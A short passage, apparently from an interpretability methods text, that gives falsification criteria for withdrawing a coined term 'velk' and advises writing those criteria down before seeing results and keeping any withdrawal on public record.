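| Withdraw if | On new questions, the direction does no better than directions from shuffled labels; or late hints work equally well at settled and open points once confidence is held fixed; or the skirting-board test points to inattention |

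Whoever coins the word should write the last two entries before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to explain a failure away. If they withdraw the word, they should keep the record public and add the reason, because people will still find "velk" in old papers and models will be trained on those papers.
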